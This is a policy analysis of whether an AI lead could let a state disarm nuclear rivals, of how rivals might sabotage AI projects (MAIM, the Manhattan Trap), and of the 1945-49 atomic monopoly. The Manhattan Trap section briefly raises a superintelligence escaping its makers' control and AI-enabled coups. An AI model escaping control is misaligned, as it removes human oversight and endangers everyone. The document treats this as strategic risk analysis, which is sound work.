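Stefanick (2025) argues in *Undersea nuclear forces* that better software can't overcome all of this, partly because a more sensitive detector also gives more false alarms. Suppose a system divides 50 million square kilometres of ocean into squares 10 kilometres across, and wrongly reports a submarine in one square out of every thousand. Each sweep produces 500 false contacts, with perhaps ten real submarines among them. The defender can add to the confusion by jamming sensors or playing submarine recordings underwater.

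Stefanick thinks new sensors will help defenders more than attackers. Russia and China keep their missile submarines fairly close to home, where sensors are much easier to install and where mines, aircraft and other ships can threaten intruders. American submarines rely on the size of the open ocean. He expects all three countries' submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI for detecting submarines. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, improves detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

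Others expect faster change. Asia Times cites a forecast by an analyst named Stupples that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, and reports Chinese claims that a new system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reply that this would take many layers of connected sensors, and presumably a lot of data on the target. The two journal studies are better evidence about known technology, but they can't rule out future discoveries.

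China's submarines are easier targets than America's or Russia's. According to *Is the Hunt Back On?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, China keeps one of its six Type 094 missile submarines on patrol at a time, and the class is roughly 100 times noisier than its American and Russian counterparts. CSIS doubts that these submarines would survive. An American lead might therefore threaten China's deterrent much sooner than a Chinese lead could threaten America's.

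### Finding mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, which can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. An attacker that knows a truck's approximate location can bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, so better AI could improve the search without any new hardware. Winter-Levy warns that a rival might not notice such a breakthrough, but would certainly notice a huge missile-defence project.

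Many countermeasures are cheap. The defender can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks or drive faster. In a war, it could shoot down satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage. A crew could also choose its next hiding place at random. No intelligence could predict that choice, though a satellite might still see the truck move.

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, Pimpale avoids much of this problem by imagining a surprise attack in peacetime. The rival's trucks would be in their garrisons, most of its submarines would be in port, and its missile silos are always in known places. The attacker's submarines near the coast could hit inland targets in under ten minutes, while the rival's leaders would need more than 15 to assess the warning and order retaliation.

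A worried rival could respond by keeping more weapons on patrol, or by preparing to launch on warning, before any warhead has landed. Both responses would make a surprise attack harder but accidental war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that nuclear powers that feared for their weapons would move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Even a complete surprise attack would leave the submarines at sea able to fire, so the attacker would still need a way to stop their missiles.

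### Stopping warheads in flight

A missile defence has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, predict where the missiles will go, and hit objects travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. AI could improve the predictions, help distinguish warheads from decoys, and design lighter interceptors. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors today, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target.

If each interceptor hits with probability p and the defender fires n at each of N warheads, the chance of stopping them all is

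P = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)ᴺ

If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of destroying its target, firing nine at each of 100 incoming warheads gives a 93 percent chance of destroying them all. That takes 900 interceptors, or 9,900 if each warhead travels with ten decoys that the defence can't distinguish from it. This calculation assumes that misses are independent, so a flaw shared by all the interceptors would make the real chance much lower.

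Pimpale proposes deploying thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space. To put 100,000 into orbit, the leader would have to launch 137 interceptors a day for two years, or 55 a day for five years.

He argues that AI could make this affordable by automating design, testing paperwork and management. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so defence is uneconomic until AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and in the same article he predicts only a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware. The interceptor would then cost as much as the missile and far more than a decoy.

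Even a tenfold fall in costs looks optimistic on Pimpale's own figures. At two rocket companies he examined, research and administration made up roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of a tenfold saving would have to come from cheaper manufacturing, materials and parts. Pimpale reasonably replies that much of a part's price also pays for engineers. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars of hardware.

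The rival could respond to the leader's missile defences by building more missiles or using hypersonic ones, which are harder to intercept because they manoeuvre. It could also bypass those defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles, and a state could smuggle bombs into the leader's territory in advance.

### Cutting the chain of command

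An attacker could block the order to fire instead of attacking the weapons themselves. AI is already good at hacking, and software needs no factories, so this route could be very quick. But American nuclear command has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command centres. Some countries' bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit.

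Winter-Levy thinks a cyber attack could delay a rival's retaliation while the attacker destroyed the rival's weapons by other means. The attacker would probably need lasting access to the rival's networks, and the longer it had access, the more likely the rival would be to notice. It also couldn't test the attack on the real networks without seeming to start a war. It could practise on a copy, but the copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

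Some states have arranged to retaliate even if their command system fails. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country is destroyed. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system meant to retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed the leadership. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) discusses proposals for an American equivalent that uses AI. Such a system would make attacking the command system much less useful, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war. The Soviet Union used a computer program, VRYAN, to assess the risk of an American first strike. In 1983, Soviet nuclear forces went on higher alert in response to a NATO exercise.

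### Drone armies and unknown weapons

Aschenbrenner imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that slip into a rival's territory, locate its nuclear forces and sabotage them. After designing the drones, the leader would need to mass-produce them, power them, move them thousands of kilometres undetected, and have them all act at once. The drones would have to enter hardened silos, and the leader would need a separate underwater fleet to reach submarines at sea.

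The speed of industrial growth matters more here than the speed of thought. A thousandfold increase in production takes about ten doublings. That would take ten years at Davidson's estimate of one doubling a year just after AGI, or ten months if factories could copy themselves every month. The rival would also have time to respond once it noticed the first drones, for instance by jamming them, as both sides do in Ukraine.

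Weapons that nobody has thought of are much harder to assess. Aschenbrenner mentions the possibility of remotely deactivating every nuclear weapon. Nobody can show that superintelligence won't find something like this, so putting the chance at zero would be unreasonable. But a new weapon would have to obey the laws of physics, and the leader would have to build it and become sure enough that it worked to risk its own cities. A discovery that used existing computers or equipment could be ready much sooner than one that needed a new industry.

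### When science outruns a weapon's service life

Nuclear forces change slowly, so a defender could also fall behind. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suppose that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one is first deployed, undersea sensing would already be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

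In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory argue that the United States couldn't keep up by modifying its existing weapons. The first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, should be finished in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. They propose preparing many different ways to retaliate, including designs that the United States developed but never deployed, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They admit that this could start an arms race. Jason Pruet co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent support for each other.

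The tenfold figure is an assumption, but sudden advances happen. Between 1994 and 2016, the best predictions of the most complex protein structures improved from about 14 to 32 percent accuracy. At that rate, researchers would not have reached the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's prediction system, until the 2070s. But AlphaFold could learn from many structures that laboratories had already measured. A system for finding submarines would have to learn from whatever recordings the attacker could get of boats whose crews try to keep them silent.

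Even after a century of progress in sensing, a country would also still have to deploy the sensors at sea. The example is a strong reason to doubt forecasts that assume the next 20 years will resemble the last 20, including Stefanick's. It is a weaker reason to expect a disarming strike, because faster science could also improve decoys and make submarines quieter.

### The limits of a perfect intelligence

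Weisiger (2025) replies to such arguments in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Weisiger contends that people overestimate what intelligence can do in war. Armies learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have ended with the German army surrounded. An AI might identify the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. Early military AI might also have blind spots that an enemy could exploit.

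Weisiger thinks speed has limits too. Well-prepared defenders spread out, hide and trade territory for time, and better reasoning would not let an attacker break through without losses. Any system that gives one side a big advantage becomes the enemy's main target, so an army that relied on AI would constantly have to replace its machines, and its factories' output would limit what it could do. Hackers would struggle to reach computers that have no connection to outside networks. And a country that won the war could still fail to govern the loser.

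This is a good answer to the claim that an AGI commanding roughly today's forces would win easily. It is much less convincing against the leader Aschenbrenner describes, which has billions of drones as well as better plans. Unpredictability stops an opponent from exploiting a player's habits, but it can't save a player whose position is already hopeless. Weisiger also mostly assumes that nuclear weapons will remain easier to hide than to find, which Aschenbrenner and Pimpale dispute.

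### How long conversion would take

Pimpale estimates that a country could break nuclear deterrence two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead. The AI in his scenario automates most programming and routine office work by the mid-2030s and helps engineers with the rest, but it isn't superintelligent. Superintelligence might shorten that time, but his estimate also requires several enormous projects to succeed at about the same time.

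The ranges below are rough judgements based on the steps each route requires. They assume that AI can do most of the design work, and they start from the point when it has a workable idea.

| Route | What remains to be done | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking command systems | Gain access and keep it secret | Weeks to a year |
| Finding mobile missiles in existing data | Check the results and plan the strikes | Months to two years |
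| Missile defence | Build and deploy thousands of interceptors, or many more | 2 to 10 years |
| Tracking submarines | Cover the oceans with sensors and drones | 2 to 15 years |
| Mass autonomous forces | Build the factories, then the machines, and get them into place | 1 to 10 years |
| Unknown weapons | Unknown | No basis for an estimate |

The quick routes don't disarm a major nuclear power by themselves, because some submarines would survive. The leader would therefore have to finish at least one of the slow routes, which would probably take two years and might take more than ten. With today's American lead of four to eight months, China would have equally good AI within the first third of a two-year American programme.

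Faster thinking shortens some of these steps far more than others. If a programme needs D years of thinking and B years of building and testing, and AI speeds up the thinking s times, it takes

T = D/s + B

years. Suppose D is four years and B is two. With thinking ten times as fast, the programme takes 2.4 years instead of six. With thinking 100 times as fast, it takes two years and two weeks. To fit the programme into a seven-month lead, the leader would have to cut the two years of building and testing to less than seven months.

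AI speeds up design, programming, data analysis and paperwork the most. It also helps a great deal when answers are easy to check. Generous and colleagues calculate that each promising idea for breaking a code might cost a million dollars from a small team of mathematicians, while AI could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. Manufacturing, rocket launches and sea trials are harder to speed up, though better robots could eventually do it. Even without such robots, a lead of several years could allow enough time for this slower work.

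Militaries may also be slow to adopt AI. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it. Adopting AI for a disarming strike would be especially difficult, because nobody could rehearse the strike against the real target. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe it, and then whether to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons on that basis.

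## What rivals could do before the advantage is complete

If a leader needs two years or more to disarm a nuclear-armed rival, the rival has at least that long to interfere. Every other power has a reason to stop a country that looks likely to dominate the world, and that reason gets stronger as the country's success looks more certain. Rivals might risk a war to prevent this, though nobody would risk one to stop a country from building somewhat better products.

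A rival has to compare the danger of waiting with the danger of acting. Suppose it sees a chance p that the leader will become dominant if nobody interferes, which would cost the rival D. An attack has a chance s of preventing this, and a chance w of starting a war that would cost W. The rival does better by attacking if

p × s × D > w × W

Rivals would probably try low-risk, deniable measures long before dangerous ones, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a rival thinks war would be twice as bad as domination. A cyberattack with a 30 percent chance of working and a 2 percent chance of starting a war is worthwhile if the rival thinks dominance is more than 13 percent likely. A missile strike with a 70 percent chance of working and a 40 percent chance of starting a war is not worthwhile even if the rival is certain the leader will otherwise win. But if the rival thinks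 domination would be as bad as war, the strike is worthwhile once dominance looks more than 57 percent likely.

### What each response needs

Sabotage that stopped the leader's research for seven months would erase a seven-month lead, provided the rival's research continued. If it only halved the leader's speed, the rival would need 14 months to catch up. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes methods ranging from hacking data centres to physical strikes on chips and power supplies. The leader can repair the damage or move its training elsewhere, so the saboteur would probably have to succeed several times. Stealing the model would also close the gap, with less risk of war.

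A preventive attack would aim to destroy the leading developer's whole programme while that was still possible. The attacker would have to hit many sites, accept the risk of nuclear retaliation, and hope that no usable copy of the model survived elsewhere. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) suggests that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer such an attack if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

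A rival could also cut off the leader's supplies. Taiwan makes many of the world's advanced chips, and China could blockade it. This would stop new chips from arriving but leave the leader with the ones it had. If the leader had planned to double its stock in a year, a complete blockade would leave it with half the chips it had planned to have by then. The blockade would also cut off China's own access to Taiwanese chips, and might start the war that China was trying to avoid.

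The other powers could pool their resources instead. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 15 months to match the leader's current model. Three such followers that shared everything would need about eight months. But they would first have to agree on who controlled the result, which could easily take longer than the seven months they would save.

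Finally, a rival could bargain for a share, such as access to the model or a say in how the leader uses it. Once dominant, the leader would no longer need to keep its promises, so the rival should ask for something it can hold on to, such as a copy of the model and enough chips on its own soil to run it. The rival also needs a believable threat. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines, but a country with nothing the leader needs would have to threaten sabotage or war.

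### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known argument about sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They predicted that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into permanent dominance. Since each side could do this to the other, neither would dare to make an outright bid for dominance. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

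Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which states instead threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that it doesn't matter much if the victim can't tell who sabotaged the project, because the project has still failed.

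MAIM depends on rivals being able to see the project. Hendrycks and Khoja think they can, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily and security at most AI companies is lax. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, had already objected that seeing a data centre doesn't reveal how dangerous the AI inside it is. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes in small steps, and no single step may seem worth fighting over.

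Hendrycks and Khoja would set the threshold for action at fully autonomous AI research, where a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation. That threshold has become less clear since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang first proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and Amodei says recursive self-improvement has started, but people still direct much of the work. A rival would struggle to say when it should have acted.

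The next assumption is that rivals can damage the project, which they probably can today. Wildeford and Delaney object that the leader could spread its training over many sites or move it into hardened ones. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting a project properly would take so much time and effort that its developer would become less competitive. The leader could also threaten massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

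Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague red lines by pointing to the same kind of threat. They note that American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid. Both sides could be right, but that would be bad for MAIM, which relies on rivals being able to threaten data centres. If a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid, it may protect data centres too.

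Rivals also have to act in time. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that deterrence needs a clear red line and a credible threat, and that MAIM doesn't yet have them. He warns that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, on most projections, it would take months to years. This fits most of the evidence on how fast software could improve, and the leader would still need time to build weapons afterwards. But in the meantime, the leader's AI might get much better at defending its networks, which would close off cyberattacks, the easiest kind of sabotage.

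Even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a country that gives up its AI project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful because the leader would have to spend money on protection, might choose less alarming research methods, and would reveal its intentions if it refused inspections. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a leader, but it gives up some of the original claim that rivals could keep each other from trying.

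Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to agree on red lines, verify each other's projects, and avoid protecting data centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Other strategists would rather make AI projects harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes this as an alternative to an all-out race, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Nobody would gain much by attacking first if every country's AI projects could survive an attack, but if only the leader's could, its rivals would lose one of their best ways to stop it.

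Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is fairly convincing as a prediction that worried states will try to disrupt each other's AI projects, but much less so as a prediction that this will produce a stable peace.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the case for racing and argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. They assume that superintelligence gives its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival.

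The first danger is war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack before the AI project is finished. It might hope to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, since people who play a game about transformative AI already take the technology seriously, and governments may not.

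The second danger is losing control of the AI. A system that can defeat every army would be catastrophic for its makers if it escaped their control. It would also have to improve very quickly to get so far ahead of everyone else's AI and weapons, which would leave little time to develop new ways of controlling it.

Even if the developer kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over foreigners. They could stage a coup much more easily, so an American victory might destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

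Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid the danger of war, none of them promising:

- Rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race against them.
- The United States might keep its project secret, but rivals could watch its data centres, energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- Rivals might think they could win, but only in a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

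Better security wouldn't solve the problem either. If spies can get in, rivals will keep up, and if they can't, rivals may attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, the expected value of holding back is 10q and that of racing is 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, so even quite unreliable inspections could give each side enough confidence to hold back.

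This result depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If it were worth 9, each side would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth more than 10, each side would race whatever the other did. A government that wants to dominate the world and feels confident of controlling both its AI and the people in charge of it might well value racing alone that highly. Katzke and Futerman rule this out by assuming that states mainly want security. Their argument is therefore strong against people who want to race in self-defence, but much weaker against a government that wants dominance for its own sake.

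### If rivals doubt that the advantage is decisive

If rivals correctly doubt that the advantage would be decisive, much of the danger of war goes away, but so does the main reason to race. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, similarly argues that the winner won't rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, but that countries will take great risks to preserve deterrence if AGI threatens it.

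Rivals might also doubt an advantage that really is decisive. They would then have little reason to attack, so the first danger in the Manhattan Trap would mostly disappear. The other two dangers would remain because they depend on what the AI can do, not on what foreign governments believe.

The defensive reason for racing would also weaken. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, so it builds one. If China's doubts cut the chance of China building one to 5 percent, the United States would be safer holding back. It might still race in case China changed its mind.

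A rival that recognized the importance of superintelligence late would be especially dangerous. It might ignore the technology for years until a demonstration convinced it within a week. By then the leader might have secured its networks and stockpiled chips, so a military strike could be the only response left. A leader that relies on its rivals' doubts needs those doubts to last until it has turned its lead into a decisive advantage.

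### Uncertainty about who is ahead

Governments may also disagree about who is stronger. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a racing country could lose the race, start a war, or lose control of its AI. Two of them also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so neither paper independently supports the other.

One argument for why AI could lead to war is that AI capability is hard to measure. A government can count a rival's planes and missiles, but it can't count AI capability in the same way, and tests of it are imprecise. Two countries could therefore both expect to win a war. One might also have secretly hacked the other's weapons, so the victim would enter a confrontation with false confidence.

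A country that expects to be weaker later could start a war before it falls behind. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars for this reason before, and some Americans wanted one against the Soviet Union in the 1940s.

Rendall and colleagues also give good reasons to doubt that a country would attack a rival's AI programme. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine a country starting a nuclear war over research that looks harmless. They think a government would be more likely to take the risk if the other side's AI were clearly in an intelligence explosion. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, but satellites and spy planes can photograph missiles, and an intelligence explosion would probably be harder to detect.

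Uncertainty makes a deliberate preventive attack less likely, because the rival can't be sure it needs one. But it makes a war by miscalculation more likely, especially if the two countries are already in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself.

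Rendall and colleagues don't think China is clearly racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States had repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales. Washington has since tightened its rules on renting chips, which may make China more worried about being left behind. If so, rules meant to lengthen the American lead could also give China a stronger reason to attack it.

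### When speed or secrecy defeats these responses

Rivals can respond in time if they notice the danger, agree on what to do and do it before the leader turns its lead into a decisive advantage. Suppose noticing takes three months, agreeing takes six and acting takes three, for a total of one year. A rival could then disrupt a missile defence that takes three years to build, but not a cyberattack on its nuclear command that takes three months to prepare.

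Speed alone probably wouldn't be enough for a leader that had to disarm a major nuclear power, because it would also have to deal with that rival's submarines. To finish before the rival acted, it would have to do years of building in less than 12 months. Factories that could copy themselves every month might make that possible, but existing factories could not. Trying to outgrow the rest of the world would give rivals even more time to act. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a gradual advantage would ever become decisive, because the losing states would see it coming and the technology would spread.

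The leader can most easily hide software and data analysis, but it would struggle to hide anything it has to build or launch in large numbers. Rivals are therefore most likely to shorten its lead through sabotage or by cutting off supplies when it still has to build a lot of hardware.

Secrecy also forces rivals to guess how close a project is to success. A government may assume the worst and attack a project that was years from success or would never have worked.

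## The United States atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States detonated the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 and dropped two more on Japan that August. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The American monopoly therefore lasted four years and six weeks, about seven times as long as today's American lead over China in AI.

Between 1945 and 1949, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb, so the monopoly didn't let the United States dominate the world. Historians disagree about whether the United States was too weak to exploit the monopoly or chose not to, and the two explanations have different implications for AI.

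### How many bombs there were

Two series of stockpile figures are in circulation, and for 1947 and 1948 one is more than twice the other.

| Year | Official count | Norris and Cochran's year-end figure | Bombs built, official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 4 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 43 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 123 |

The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The higher figures come from Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997) and also appear in a table by Gartner in the standard reference work *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

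The two series probably describe the same stockpile at different times of year. The Department of Energy doesn't date its counts, but from 1946 on the date was almost certainly 30 June, when the government's financial year ended. Norris and Cochran list the same total explosive yields by financial year. They also cite a count of at least 292 nuclear components on 30 June 1950, close to the official 299 bombs for that year. The 1945 figure must be from later in the year, because the United States had no bombs before July.

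The year-end figures look like estimates made from the official counts. Each is the average of the official counts for that year and the next, rounded up to a whole bomb. The 1948 figure, for example, is 110, the average of 50 and 170. The official counts are therefore the better guide, and the higher year-end figures add little independent evidence.

These bombs were also weak by later standards. The 170 bombs in the official count for 1949 had a combined yield of 4.19 megatons, less than half the yield of the single hydrogen device the United States tested in November 1952.

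### Too few cores, crews and bombers

The United States built only four bombs in 1947. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that technical trouble threatened to close at least part of the Hanford plant, which made plutonium for the bombs' cores and polonium for the initiators that start the chain reaction. Polonium loses half its radioactivity every 138 days, so a long closure would have disabled existing bombs and prevented new ones. When President Truman learned the true size of the stockpile in 1947, a witness thought he "looked grim and gray". Military planners estimated that they needed about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union.

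The United States had no atomic bombs ready to drop. *Engineer Memoirs*, an army engineer's recollections, explains that they were stored as separate parts, which a special team would assemble only when the military wanted to use them. Scientists and engineers had done this work during the war, but many of them then went home. David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) reports that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one bomb. Each bomb was so big that the crew had to lower it into a pit, roll the aircraft over it and hoist it in.

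Ordinary bombers couldn't carry the atomic bomb. The United States ended the war with 46 specially modified B-29s, but only 23 still worked at the end of 1946. The three types of modified bomber that Norris and Cochran list add up to 60 aircraft in December 1948, 121 six weeks later and 225 at the start of 1950. The United States therefore acquired most of its ability to deliver atomic bombs in the last year of the monopoly or after it.

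At the official rate of growth, the stockpile reached 400 bombs around March 1951. Converting the lead into a stockpile of that size therefore took about five years and eight months, but the lead lasted just over four years.

Even 400 bombs might not have been enough to defeat the Soviet Union. In May 1949, a military committee found that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not do so, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. Rosenberg writes that the plan called for 133 bombs, which the committee expected to kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. But the Soviet army could still have advanced into Western Europe.

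In Offtackle, the war plan of December 1949, American planners expected the Western allies to lose most of Western Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and then fight their way back in campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945. Holloway concludes that in the first five years after 1945, neither side's planners thought atomic bombs alone would win a world war.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet atomic project was small until the United States showed that a bomb would work. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrenti Beria, his secret police chief, in charge of a crash programme. The Soviet government wanted a bomb by about the start of 1948. It got one 20 months late, but still only four years after Stalin's order, even though the war had devastated the country.

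Uranium was the Soviet project's main bottleneck. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American project, thought the United States and Britain had secured nearly all the world's good ore. *Stalin and the Bomb* (Holloway, 1994) recounts how Soviet teams found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in occupied Germany, then expanded mining in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. Much of the ore was poor, but Stalin could order enormous numbers of people to mine and refine it. The first Soviet experimental reactor started in December 1946, and the first plutonium production reactor started in mid-1948.

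Spies helped the Soviet Union design its first atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Two other people at Los Alamos, Ted Hall and David Greenglass, also passed on information. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American one because Beria wanted a design that was known to work.

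Most estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet Union are around two years. Holloway's book suggests that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. A US congressional committee concluded in 1951 that they had saved it at least 18 months. The strongest evidence is that Soviet physicists successfully tested their own design in September 1951, which was lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American bomb. But they developed it after learning from the stolen plans, so the date doesn't show exactly how long they would have needed on their own.

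Michael Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) pays more attention to what the Soviet Union could learn legally. In August 1945, the American government published the Smyth Report, a general account of how it had built the bomb, and a Soviet publisher soon printed a translation. Gordin also stresses how much checking Soviet scientists had to do before they could trust stolen information. Both points make it harder to say precisely how many months the spies saved. Gordin and Holloway agree that the Soviet Union still had to build the mines, reactors and factories itself.

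Perfect American security would therefore probably have extended the monopoly from four years to about six. Most American officials expected it to last longer than that. Groves talked of up to 20 years. In July 1948, the CIA judged that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953 and the earliest possible date was mid-1950. It repeated those dates on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test and three days before Truman announced it.

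Some forecasts were much more accurate. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, warned in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* also mentions an estimate of four or five years. The accurate forecasts assumed that Soviet scientists could do roughly what American ones had done, whereas Groves's forecast relied on a shortage of ore that was much less severe than he thought.

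The next American lead was shorter. The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb design in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type nine months later and a full one in November 1955, so the lead lasted three years at most.

### What the monopoly bought

The United States first tried to exchange its monopoly for international control of atomic energy. In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic work and inspect every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs in stages once the system was working.

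Under the American plan for international control, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and end its own project while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. The Soviet Union proposed instead that all countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons, then agree on controls. In July 1946, during the talks, the United States exploded two of its few bombs in Pacific tests. The negotiations had effectively failed by the end of the year.

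Baruch's terms made Soviet agreement less likely, but they probably weren't the only obstacle. Stalin was already pursuing a bomb as fast as he could, and his government would have found foreign inspectors hard to accept under any plan.

The monopoly didn't help much in ordinary diplomacy either. American officials hoped it would make Stalin more willing to compromise at the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945. Instead he became more stubborn, adopting a policy he called "tenacity and steadfastness", because he feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure.

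The Berlin crisis was a partial success for the United States. In June 1948, the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin, and the Western powers supplied the city by air. Truman sent B-29s to Europe in July to signal that the United States would defend Western Europe with atomic weapons if necessary. Holloway calls this the most overt use of the bomb in support of foreign policy. But those B-29s weren't modified to carry atomic bombs. The United States had about 50 bombs and probably fewer than 60 aircraft that could deliver them.

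Stalin didn't attack the Berlin airlift, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949. Some American officials concluded that the bombers had worked. The bombers may have made him more careful, but the airlift kept West Berlin supplied, and Stalin had his own reasons to avoid another war. He had also started the blockade despite the American monopoly.

The monopoly had more effect on American allies. The bomb gave the United States enough confidence to promise to defend Western Europe in the treaty that created NATO in April 1949. That commitment was valuable, but the Soviet Union already controlled the eastern half of the continent.

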